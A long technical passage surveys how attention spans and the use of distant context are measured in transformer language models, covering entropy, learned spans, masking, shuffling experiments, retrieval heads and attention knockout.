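Attention entropy is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and rises as the attention becomes more even. It ignores distance, so a head that attends only to the previous token has the same entropy as one that attends only to the token 100 back. Vig and Belinkov found a moderate correlation of 0.61 between entropy and span in GPT-2. Many heads in the first two layers spread their attention widely, which may explain why these layers had longer spans than the next three. But the head with the longest span, 14.2 tokens, had an entropy of only 0.41. It focused on individual words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart.

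The share of attention within a window distinguishes all three patterns in the table, but the result depends on the window's size. With a window of 1,000 tokens, all three heads would score 100%.

A small transformer trained on arithmetic expressions shows how an average attention span can suggest the wrong pattern. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) trained a two-layer model with about 166,000 parameters to decide whether expressions such as "id + id × id" are well formed. The model learned from expressions of up to 12 tokens and remained 100% accurate on flat expressions (those without nested brackets) of up to 1,000 tokens. Wei wanted to know whether it worked by passing information between neighbours, as the paper's main system, a cellular automaton, must.

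Wei divided the average span by the length of the expression. On this scale, a head that attends only to its own position scores 0, and one that attends evenly in both directions scores about a third. The model gave almost all of its attention to a few positions near the start, but it scored between 0.28 and 0.38, about the same as if it had spread its attention evenly.

An expression of five tokens shows how this can happen. If every position attends only to the second token, the distances are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 1.4, and dividing by 5 gives 0.28. Uniform attention gives 0.32, and attending only to the first token gives 0.40. Wei describes the measured scores as slightly more dispersed than uniform attention, but average distance doesn't measure dispersion, and the attention behind those scores was highly concentrated. The scores do answer Wei's original question, because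 they rule out a mostly local pattern.

Wei calls the early positions attention sinks but also suggests that other tokens send them information and read an answer back. That would make these positions an active part of the computation, unlike the first token in most language models. Wei didn't measure the value vectors or block these positions, so the experiment doesn't show which description is right.

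### A census of one model's attention

Breaking attention down by distance avoids reducing a head to one number. Oskin did this for all the heads of Mistral-7B, using the same passages from novels as in his measurement of sinks. He set aside the 60% of attention that went to sinks, then sorted the rest by how far back each token was and what function it might have. For example, a head may attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word, to the start of a sentence or to a matching quotation mark.

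| Target | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The position's own token | 7.2% |
| Previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Repeated words, sentence starts, numbers and other special targets | 11.7% |

The five nearby categories make up just over half of the non-sink attention, but they would add only about 7 tokens to an average span, taking the middle of each band as its distance. The two distant categories would add about 180 if their tokens were 500 positions back on average. The average would therefore mostly depend on where in the distant text the remaining attention fell.

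The mixture also changes little with depth. The nearby categories receive 48% to 57% of the non-sink attention in every group of layers, and distant content words receive 18% or 19%. This differs from the increase in span that Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2's deepest layers, but Oskin used a larger model, longer texts and a different measure.

Most heads combine several kinds of attention, and a typical head's largest category contains only 23% of its non-sink attention. Heads also differ in how often they do almost nothing, giving at least 90% of their attention to sinks. A quarter of heads do this at more than 22.6% of positions, and another quarter at fewer than 0.4%. An average over positions mixes these inactive positions with the ones where the head is active.

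Oskin's broad definition of a sink also affects these shares. It includes the first 64 positions of each passage, so the distant categories leave out any useful attention to those positions. The passages are 2,048 tokens long, so the census can't show how the model attends over longer distances.

Oskin also tested whether attention in each category helps predict the model's next token. He used the 16 heads with the most attention in a category as a copying rule. The rule predicts that whatever followed the current word at the place these heads attend to will follow it again. He then measured how much this rule improved a simple forecaster based on word counts.

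Distant attention is split almost equally between content words and function words or punctuation, but only attention to content words helped much with prediction. For distant function words and punctuation, the rule raised agreement with the model's top prediction by only 0.14 and 0.06 percentage points on the two halves of the data. For distant content words, the rule used 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word, and it raised agreement by about 1.6 points on both halves. The best rules that chose an earlier occurrence without using attention added less than 1 point.

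This test detects copying, so it can miss attention that matters in other ways. For example, a head may use a nearby word to work out the meaning of a phrase. Attention to the previous token also added almost nothing, but that doesn't mean a language model can ignore the previous word. Oskin didn't remove any heads in the census, so it doesn't show which kinds of attention the model needed.

### Spans that a model learns

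A learned attention span is a limit on how far a head can look, which the model adjusts during training. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, gave each head its own limit *z* and multiplied the exponential of each attention score by a mask that depends on the distance *x*:

$$m_z(x)=\min\left[\max\left[\frac{R+z-x}{R},\,0\right],\,1\right]$$

They set *R*, which controls how gradually the mask falls, to 32. If *z* is 100, the mask leaves the exponentials unchanged for tokens up to 100 positions back, halves the exponential at 116 and sets those from 132 onwards to zero. The softmax then divides by the total of the masked exponentials, so the weights still sum to 1.

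The training objective includes a cost for reaching further:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_i z_i$$

Here *M* is the number of heads in each layer. All limits start at zero, so a head's span grows only if the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty for a longer span. A span measured in an ordinary head need not improve prediction, because that head can attend to distant tokens without a penalty.

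Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained models that predict text one character at a time. The maximum span was 8,192 characters, but the average learned span was 314 in a 12-layer model and 245 in a 24-layer model. The 24-layer model predicted slightly better than Transformer-XL, an earlier 24-layer model with a span of 3,800 characters (1.07 bits per character against 1.08).

Spans again vary widely between heads, which the averages don't show. In a 12-layer model with a maximum span of 4,096 characters, every head in the lowest five layers stayed at the minimum span of 32, while a few heads in the higher layers reached several thousand. Spans were generally longer in higher layers but didn't increase steadily from layer to layer.

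In another version, the limit varied with the text. It rose at the beginning of words and in the middle of compounds, such as when the model had to predict the "l" in "overlook". The next character in these places is hard to guess from the last few. This version performed as well as the one with fixed limits.

Learned spans are better evidence of how much context a model needs than measured ones, because they show that a model can predict well while most of its heads have access to little text. But they also depend on λ, the weight of the penalty on long spans. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues raised the maximum to 8,192 characters, the limits did not grow beyond 4,000 until the researchers cut λ to a quarter. A learned span therefore shows how far back attention improved prediction enough to outweigh a given penalty. It is also a maximum, so a head with a limit of 3,000 characters may still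 give most of its attention to the last ten.

### Spans and the context a model needs

A model with a short span in every layer can still use distant text, because the vectors a head attends to may already contain information that earlier layers brought from further back. Sukhbaatar and colleagues make this point when describing how attention layers work. The formula counts attention to a vector 20 positions back as a distance of 20, wherever the information in that vector came from.

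Long spans don't show need either, especially when they come from sinks. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Removing a head that gave most of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker consistently made almost no difference. In a long text, these heads would have some of the longest spans in the model if the calculation included the marker. (Removing the marker itself is much more harmful.)

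Removing many such heads at once can make the model worse. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. MMLU is also a weak test of long-range attention, since its questions are mostly short.

Jeon and Ham found a case where span did identify heads that mattered for distant information. They gave LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, documents with hidden words in the middle and the evidence for them at varying distances on both sides. In each layer, they compared the quarter of heads with the longest spans and the quarter with the shortest. Removing the long-span heads reduced accuracy considerably more than removing the short-span heads, and the difference grew as the evidence moved further away. The ranking of heads by span was also stable across texts, with an average correlation of 0.94.

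However, the effect of removing long-span heads varied greatly between layers. In their method for strengthening the model's use of distant context, Jeon and Ham used span to choose heads within a layer, but they chose the layers by removing heads and measuring the damage. Span was a good way to find candidate heads in this model, but it couldn't show which mattered most.

In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical use of such rankings, deciding which heads can do without distant text. They limited some heads in Qwen3 models to the latest 1,024 tokens, without further training. One method chose the heads that attended most to nearby tokens. Their own method tried limiting different combinations of heads and kept the combinations that preserved the model's performance. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks on which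 the unrestricted model scored 57.1.

| Share of heads restricted | Heads chosen by nearby attention | Heads chosen by search |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43.0 | 52.2 |
| 50% | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| 75% | 26.0 | 31.6 |

The ranking by attention had some use. On tests that hide a fact in a long text, restricting half of the heads by this ranking lowered the score from 99.1 to 84.4, while restricting half of the layers at random lowered it to 15.4. The search scored 90.3, but it had an advantage because it used similar tests to choose the heads.

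When the target was half of all heads, the search left unrestricted 26% to 30% of the heads it restricted when the target was a quarter. Ghaddar and colleagues argue that a head's role can change once other heads lose access to distant text, so no fixed ranking of heads can be right for every target. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since the search could try only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

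## What does masking distant context show?

A span restriction stops a model from attending beyond a set distance, to measure how much worse its predictions become. Unlike an average attention span, this tests whether the model needs to attend that far. Three other tests of distant context are easily confused with it but measure different things.

| Test | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
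| Cutting the input | The model receives only the most recent text | How well does this model predict without any distant text? |
| Restricting the span in every layer | No head can attend beyond a set distance, but the model still receives the whole text | Does this model depend on direct attention over long distances? |
| Shuffling or replacing distant text | The distant text loses its word order, some of its words or all of its content | Which features of the distant text does this model depend on? |
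| Training a new model with a short window | The model never learns to use more text than the window holds | How much does distant text help, compared with a model that has learned to do without it? |

Suppose a novel names a ship on page 1, and a language model must predict the same name on page 20. Cutting pages 1 to 19 removes the name from the input. Limiting how far back each position can attend leaves the name in the input, so information about it may still reach page 20 through the positions in between. Shuffling the words on page 1 keeps the name but destroys the sentence around it. A new model trained on single pages may learn to guess the name from other clues on page 20, and so do better than the original model after the cut.

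### How information gets past a mask

In a left-to-right model with a window of *w* positions, including the current one, each position can attend at most *w* − 1 positions back. With a window of three, position 5 can attend to positions 3, 4 and 5. But after the first layer, the vector at position 3 may already contain information from position 1. When position 5 attends to position 3 in the second layer, it can pick up that information from four positions back. Each further layer extends the reach by the same amount, so for *L* layers the maximum is:

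$$R=L\,(w-1)$$

With 32 layers and a window of 4,096, information can travel across up to 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 positions. Every word of a 100,000-token novel could therefore influence the prediction of the token that follows it, although no head can attend more than 4,095 positions back. To guarantee that no information arrives from more than 4,095 positions back, the mask would have to limit each layer to 127 positions back.

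The distance over which a model could relay information between attention windows is only an upper limit on how much context it uses. To relay a ship's name across many windows, the positions in between have to copy it forward before there is any sign that the model will need it. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a 22-layer model whose heads attended to the previous 256 tokens. The model could in principle use about 5,000 tokens of context, but its predictions hardly improved beyond 1,000 tokens, and it never used anything beyond 3,000.

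### Cutting and shuffling text for a recurrent model

Some of the earliest tests of this kind used recurrent networks, which have no attention weights to mask. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave a trained LSTM, then a standard type of recurrent network, only the most recent part of each text. Perplexity came within about 1% of its full-text value once the model had 150 tokens of a newspaper article or 250 tokens of a Wikipedia article. This pattern held across different model sizes and training settings.

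How much text the model needed depended on the word it was predicting. It relied on only the last 10 tokens for words like "the", no more than 50 for common words in general, and more than 200 for rarer ones.

Khandelwal and colleagues also altered parts of the previous 300 tokens. Shuffling words within a stretch of 20 tokens hardly affected the predictions unless the stretch was the most recent one. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing those tokens with random text made the predictions worse. The LSTM therefore used the distant words but not their order.

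The model also made little use of any particular distant word. For target words that had last appeared more than 50 tokens earlier, removing all of the distant text raised perplexity by 12%, while removing only the earlier occurrences of the word raised it by 2%. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the model retained only the rough topic of the distant text.

They had not trained the LSTM on shortened or shuffled texts, so they describe the losses they measured as upper bounds. Cutting their model's input to 13 tokens raised perplexity by about 25%. They compare this with a recurrent model that Chelba and colleagues (2017) trained with only 13 tokens of context, whose perplexity was just 8% above that of a model with unlimited context. The two studies' training also differed in other ways, so training with short contexts may not explain the whole difference.

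### Which features of distant text are useful

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided this problem by training a separate model for each alteration. Their models had the architecture of GPT-2 and learned from Wikipedia articles. Each model received 512 altered tokens followed by up to 512 intact ones. O'Connor and Andreas compared its prediction error with that of a model that received everything intact and a model that didn't receive the first 512 tokens at all:

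$$A=\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

If the error is 3.00 without the distant text, 2.90 with it and 2.95 with an altered version, *A* is 50%, so the alteration removes half of the benefit. The table gives *A* for several alterations, first for predictions up to 256 tokens after the altered text and then for predictions 256 to 512 tokens after it.

| Alteration | Up to 256 tokens after | 256–512 tokens after |
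|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into groups of three words and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the preceding 512 tokens of the article | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

These transformers, unlike Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM, clearly used the order of words in distant text. They used the order of sentences much less. Replacing the distant text with earlier text from the same article worked poorly, so the distant text provided more than the topic.

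The paper's results section reports that shuffling the words within sentences removes 55% of the usable information at the longer distance, and that deleting all words except nouns removes 20% at the shorter one. But the abstract says that each removes less than 15%.

All these percentages are also shares of a small benefit. Increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

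When O'Connor and Andreas deleted words from the text only at test time, predictions became considerably worse, even for deletions that had barely affected models trained on such text. Much of the decline must have come from giving the model a kind of input it hadn't seen in training.

Newly trained models may overfit, learning the training texts too closely. At the longer distance, models given only the content words predicted slightly better than those given the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletion reduced overfitting. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained on simple stories. Longer contexts improved predictions but widened the gap between performance on training texts and on new ones.

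### Context beyond 2,000 tokens

Sun and colleagues mainly studied the Routing Transformer, a language model with 490 million parameters that could process 8,192 tokens at once. Most of its layers attended only to nearby tokens, but some heads in the top two layers could select related tokens from anywhere in the text. The researchers ran it on books published before 1919 and measured how well it predicted the tokens near the end of each passage.

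On average, context beyond the most recent 2,000 tokens made no visible difference. Shuffling up to 6,000 tokens of the distant text, or replacing it with text from another book, hardly changed overall perplexity either.

Distant text helped with some tokens. About a tenth of the tokens tested had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back, and the model's predictions of these kept improving up to the full 8,000 tokens of context. Deleting the earlier occurrences made these tokens harder to predict. Distant text also helped with the later pieces of words that the model splits, and slightly with rare tokens. In one example, the model predicted "Chapter V" when "Chapter IV" had appeared 2,300 tokens earlier. Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the error on the later number by more than 10, a very large increase for one token.

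The model could not copy longer passages from distant text. Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the upcoming tokens into the earlier text. The model predicted those tokens very well if the copy was within the latest 512 tokens but gained nothing if it was more than 2,000 tokens back. More context also didn't help the model pick the real continuation of a passage from six candidates. They concluded that the model used distant text only in superficial ways, such as copying rare tokens.

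### Why an average can hide the effect

The result for all tokens and the result for copied tokens are compatible because perplexity is calculated from an average. Each token's loss is its negative log probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The gain from distant text for token *t* is the difference between two log probabilities:

$$g_t=\log p(x_t\mid\text{full text})-\log p(x_t\mid\text{recent text})$$

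Suppose the distant text improves the predictions of 2% of tokens by 1.5 nats each and has no effect on the rest. A gain of 1.5 nats makes a token about 4.5 times as probable, for example raising its probability from 20% to 90%. But the mean loss falls by only 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so masking the distant text would multiply it by $e^{0.03}\approx1.03$. On a graph, an increase from 10.0 to 10.3 would look like a plateau.

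The average would fall by the same amount if every token became 3% more probable. Distant text would then never matter much, whereas in the first case it decides whether the model gets certain words right. A few of those words may be the names, numbers and definitions that a reader cares about most.

Small losses on many tokens can offset large gains on a few, leaving the mean almost unchanged. If the other 98% of tokens each lost 0.03 nats, the mean gain would be only 0.0006 nats.

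A model can also predict well on average without using any distant text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) argues that a model like Llama 2, which predicts each token from at most the previous 4,096, can be good at predicting the words of long texts even though it can't understand them.

### Measuring single tokens in newer models

Newer models' predictions keep improving as context grows well beyond 2,000 tokens. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three models with windows of at least 100,000 tokens on six books from the collection that Sun and colleagues had used. For Yi-6B, the mean loss fell from 2.105 with 2,000 tokens of context to 2.015 with 64,000. Hu and colleagues call these figures perplexities, but they are average log losses, so perplexity itself fell by about 9%.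 It fell by 8% and 10% in the other two models.

They then checked how the probability of individual tokens changed each time they doubled the context. 40% to 55% of tokens became more probable, and 35% to 46% became less probable. They conclude that a large share of tokens benefits from distant text. The counts are weak evidence for this, because they include even the slightest change. If extra text moved every probability up or down a little at random, about half of the tokens would appear to benefit.

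In Hu and colleagues' results, nouns and adjectives gained the most from the added text, and function words and punctuation generally gained the least. Tokens also gained more when the five-token sequence they completed appeared more often in the added text, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.53. This suggests that repetition, which mattered in Sun and colleagues' model, still accounts for part of the benefit. Longer contexts also made the models more confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions, which may explain some of the improvement in perplexity.

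Another approach is to find the shortest context a model needs to predict each token correctly. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, did this with LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, using documents of up to 7,000 tokens. They masked everything except the most recent 32 tokens, then gradually revealed more until the model's first choice was the correct token, with a probability at least 0.2 above its second choice. For 75% to 80% of the tokens, the most recent 96 tokens were enough.

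This figure covers only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently with the full text. It leaves out harder tokens, where more context might have helped but not enough for a correct, confident prediction. The test can also miss large gains on the tokens it includes. If recent text gives the right word a probability of 0.45 and the next most likely word 0.20, the right word counts as needing only recent text, even if distant text would raise its probability to 0.95.

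Vakilian and colleagues therefore also looked for the shortest context that reproduced the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. A short context was still often sufficient, but less often than before. Under the stricter of two thresholds, some tokens needed nearly the full text, mainly in the shorter documents.

A third approach still measures perplexity, but only on tokens that depend on distant text. LongPPL (Fang et al., 2025) selects tokens that a reference model predicts much better with a long context than with a short one. Using a separate model to choose the tokens avoids circularity. Tokens chosen because they gained most in the tested model would show a large gain even if much of it was due to chance.

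Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, used LongPPL to compare small language models in which every second layer can attend to the whole text. The layers in between have attention windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or recurrent units that carry a summary forward. All the models had almost the same mean loss. Their LongPPL scores differed considerably early in training, and the models with the 2,048-token window did worst. (Qiao and colleagues measured the mean loss on ordinary web text and LongPPL on long government reports, so part of the contrast may come from the texts.)

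They attribute the poor scores to what they call "large-window laziness". If a local window already contains most of what the model needs, training does little to make the other layers learn to retrieve distant information. The gaps shrank with more training, so a test that trains a new model with a different window can give different results depending on when training stops.

### An example from RNA

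In *RIBOSPAN*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually complete span restriction test on a model trained on RNA sequences, where each token is one of RNA's four nucleotides. The model has 32 layers and 1.61 billion parameters, and it learned to predict hidden nucleotides in sequences up to 10,240 nucleotides long. Like BERT, it can attend in both directions.

Their rule permits attention between positions *i* and *j* only if

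$$|i-j|\le w-1$$

They applied it in every layer of the trained model and left the parameters and position encodings unchanged. They then hid 15% of the nucleotides in ten complete molecules, each 10,240 nucleotides long, and counted how many the model predicted correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right. The hidden positions were the same in every run, so differences in accuracy could not come from harder or easier targets. The table gives the share of blocked pairs, calculated from the rule, and 95% confidence intervals.

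| Span *w* | Pairs of positions blocked | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 90% | 49.6% | −11.2 (−18.3 to −4.9) |
| 1,024 | 81% | 52.7% | −8.2 (−13.9 to −2.8) |
| 2,048 | 64% | 56.0% | −4.8 (−9.0 to −1.1) |
| 4,096 | 36% | 59.9% | −0.9 (−2.0 to 0.0) |
| 8,192 | 4% | 60.9% | +0.1 (−0.1 to 0.2) |
| 10,240 | Almost none | 60.8% | – |

The span of 10,240 is a check on the method. It blocks only the few pairs of positions more than 10,239 apart, at opposite ends of the sequence, so accuracy should match that of the unrestricted model. It did, at 60.81% against 60.86%. Without this check, a bug in the masking code could have been mistaken for the effect of losing context. The 0.05-point difference also shows how much the results vary for purely numerical reasons.

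The losses at 2,048 and below are good evidence that the model uses direct attention over more than 2,000 positions. At 4,096, the loss is small and could be zero, though the interval also includes a loss of two points. All of these estimates are rough because they come from only ten molecules.

None of the restrictions removed the distant text. Even with a span of 512, the 32 layers could relay information over 32 × 511 = 16,352 positions, which is longer than the whole molecule. Another measurement by Wang and colleagues shows whether this happened. They rearranged the 320 nucleotides in the middle of each molecule and measured how much the final vectors changed at least 3,720 positions away. Their measure of change is 0 when a vector's direction stays the same.

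| Span *w* | Change in distant vectors |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 0.00079 |
| 4,096 | 0.00075 |
| 2,048 | 0.00009 |
| 512 | 0.00001 |

The effect of rearranging a short stretch in the middle almost disappeared once the span was too short for distant positions to attend to that stretch directly. The model could have relayed the information but hardly did. But the effect was very small even at the full span, and rearranging one short stretch may not reveal everything the model relays.

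Wang and colleagues also tested a model with the same design that had trained only on sequences of up to 1,024 nucleotides. Restricting its attention to a span of 1,024 raised its accuracy on the long molecules from 31.0% to 49.6%, whereas the same restriction lowered the other model's accuracy by about 8 points. For the model trained on short sequences, attention over distances not seen in training therefore reduced accuracy overall.

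### Controls for other explanations

A restriction can make predictions worse because the model loses distant information, or because it never encountered such a restriction in training. The best control is to train a second model under the restriction, as O'Connor and Andreas did for altered text, but this is expensive for large models.

The short-trained RNA model is a partial substitute. If unfamiliarity had caused most of the long-trained model's loss at a span of 1,024, the short-trained model should have done better there, because it was trained only on short distances. It did slightly worse (49.6% against 52.7%). But this test also differed from its training, because attention runs in both directions and each position could attend to up to 2,047 positions, about twice as many as before.

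Masking distant context can also cut positions off from an attention sink, which can severely damage the model's performance, as when Llama-2-13B loses access to its first four tokens. An experiment can control for this by keeping those tokens visible from every position while masking the rest of the distant text. This is safe in a left-to-right model because the first four tokens can attend only to one another, so they can't pass on information from later text. In a model that attends in both directions, a token exempt from the mask could collect information from the whole text and make it available to every position, so the mask must still limit what that token attends to.

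Losing a sink at the start of the sequence doesn't seem to explain the RNA results. With a span of 4,096, 60% of positions can no longer attend to the first one, yet accuracy fell by less than a point. Losing a sink elsewhere in the sequence could still have contributed to the larger drops in accuracy at shorter spans.

Cutting the input carries less risk of this kind. The first remaining token can attend only to itself, like the first token of any text, so it can become the new sink. Models always trained with a special marker in first position are an exception, so the marker should stay in front of the shortened text.

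Cutting the earlier part of the input can also change the position encodings, which tell a model where each token is. GPT-2, for example, numbers positions from the start of the text, so every remaining token gets a new number. Vakilian and colleagues avoided this by supplying the full text and masking the earlier part. O'Connor and Andreas replaced the words they removed with padding tokens at the beginning. For their tests of a model trained on ordinary text, they included padding in its training so that the model would be familiar with it.

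The opposite problem arises when a text is longer than any in training, as with the short-trained RNA model. Wang and colleagues rescaled its positions with a method called YaRN, which raised accuracy from 31.0% to 39.3%, but the span restriction achieved 49.6% without rescaling. To measure how much a model uses distant text, it is therefore better to use texts no longer than those it was trained on, as Wang and colleagues did with the long-trained model.

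Finally, distant information can arrive through layers that the mask doesn't affect. HydraRNA, another model in the same study, uses attention in only two of its 12 layers, and the others are recurrent layers that also pass information along the sequence. Restricting the two attention layers to 4,096 positions changed its accuracy only from 42.8% to 44.4%. This result is weak evidence about whether the model needs distant context, because the other ten layers could still supply it.

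Qiao and colleagues dealt with this by restricting each kind of layer separately to about 2,048 tokens. Restricting the full-attention layers made LongPPL much worse in all six mixed models, while restricting the other layers made little difference. In three of the models, those other layers already had windows of 2,048 tokens or less, so the second result is informative only for the three with recurrent layers. It suggests that these three models used little distant information from their recurrent summaries.

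The full-attention layers could still have relayed information under the restriction. The models had nine such layers, enough to reach back about 18,000 tokens, more than the 16,000 they were trained on. Their predictions still got much worse, so relaying was not an adequate substitute for direct attention.

To test for relaying, one can keep the mask in place and replace the distant text. If the predictions change, information from that text must still be reaching them. If they stay the same across many replacements, the mask has in effect removed the distant text, and the result can be interpreted as if the text had been cut.

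## Does changing attention change what a current language model does?

Changing attention can change what a model does, but the effect depends on which attention changes. Blocking one position from attending to another in certain layers has cut the probability of a correct answer by more than half, and removing about 5% of a model's attention heads has stopped it from reliably finding a fact in a long document. Raising attention to a whole class of words in every head has had little consistent effect. None of the models tested is among the strongest of 2026, but several are much closer to today's systems than BERT is.

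### Ablation, knockout and patching

Ablating a head, by setting its output to zero or to an average, tests whether the model depends on it for a given set of prompts. But ablation removes everything the head adds, from every position it attends to, so it can't show which of its attention weights mattered. (The pruning of translation models' syntactic heads has the same limitation.)

Attention knockout blocks the link between two positions. The researcher sets the score from position *r* to position *c* to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers, so *r* gives *c* a weight of zero. Distance masks do the same to all pairs of positions more than a set distance apart. If the model's answer changes, *r* was probably getting something it needed directly from *c* in those layers. The test doesn't show which head carried the information, because it blocks the link in all of them.

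Patching replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a head's attention pattern or output, and inserts it into a run on another prompt.

Whether to insert a head's attention pattern or its output from another run depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the country in both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". Inserting the second prompt's pattern into the first run changes nothing, because the patterns are the same. Inserting the head's output from the second run brings in information about Japan and may change the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo".

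Two prompts can also produce different attention patterns. "Alice" completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", while "Bob" completes the same text with "Alice gave a drink to". If a head attends to the name that completes the sentence, inserting its pattern from the second prompt into the first moves its attention from "Alice" to "Bob" but keeps the first prompt's values. If the model then answers "Bob", the change in attention weights caused the change in answer. Patching a pattern is therefore the most direct of these tests of a claim about attention weights.

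### Tracing how a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues used knockout to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". They chose about 1,200 prompts that the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, and about the same number for GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

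The model predicts the answer from the last position, "by". Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position either to the subject, "Beats Music", or to the other words. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer could have reached the last position in the layer before.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect information about the question before it collects information about the subject.

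To find out what the heads moved, Geva and colleagues converted vectors from intermediate layers into scores for possible next tokens, as the model normally does only after the last layer. In the upper layers, almost half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the subject's last position were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Most of this information came from the early feedforward networks. Cancelling ten layers of their updates at that position reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

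The attention layers then selected the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the highest-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output at the last position. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject's last position, so the heads did more than copy the highest-ranked word there.

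An attention map of "Beats Music is owned by" might show a thick line from "by" to "Music". It would not show that the vector at "Music" already contained facts about the company, or that the heads had extracted one of them. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before the model had added most of these facts, the answer emerged up to 50% less often. This replaced the keys as well as the values, so changed attention weights may explain some of the drop.

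Models differ in how much they use attention and feedforward networks to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more than the feedforward networks at the subject's last token.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used attention patterns to pick out heads and then tested what happened without them. They hid a sentence, such as one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head copies a token if its largest weight is on that token in the hidden sentence at the moment when the model writes the same token. Its retrieval score is the share of the sentence that it copies:

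$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head *h* copies. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the same method for detecting these heads. The score depends on more than attention, since the attended token also has to match the model's output.

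Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and called it a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed that threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Further training changed the scores little, with correlations above 0.8 between a base model and its later versions, but correlations between different model families were below 0.1.

They then masked heads and tested the models on new hidden sentences. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score below 50. Masking random heads did much less damage. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

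The errors also fit the idea that these heads retrieve the information. A model with some of them masked might mention the sandwich but omit the park. When unmasked models hallucinated an answer, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, an attention sink. When they gave a wrong answer from the surrounding text, the heads were attending to the wrong passage.

Random heads are a rather weak control, because many heads may matter little for any task. A better control would be heads that matter just as much for predicting ordinary text. Still, masking retrieval heads barely affected Mistral when it answered test questions directly, presumably from what it had learned in training. Masking hurt it much more when it wrote out its reasoning first, which requires looking back at the question and its own earlier steps. So the damage was at least fairly specific to retrieving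 information from the text.

### Raising attention to function words

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the opposite kind of change. They thought that articles, prepositions and punctuation might act as relays that carry context forward, and asked whether giving these function tokens more attention would help a model use earlier text. They added a bonus δ to the score of every function token, in every head and layer:

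$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+\delta f_j)}{\sum_l\exp(s_{il}+\delta f_l)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the usual score, and $f_j$ is 1 for a function token and 0 otherwise. They tried values of δ from 0.1 to 2 on Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens.

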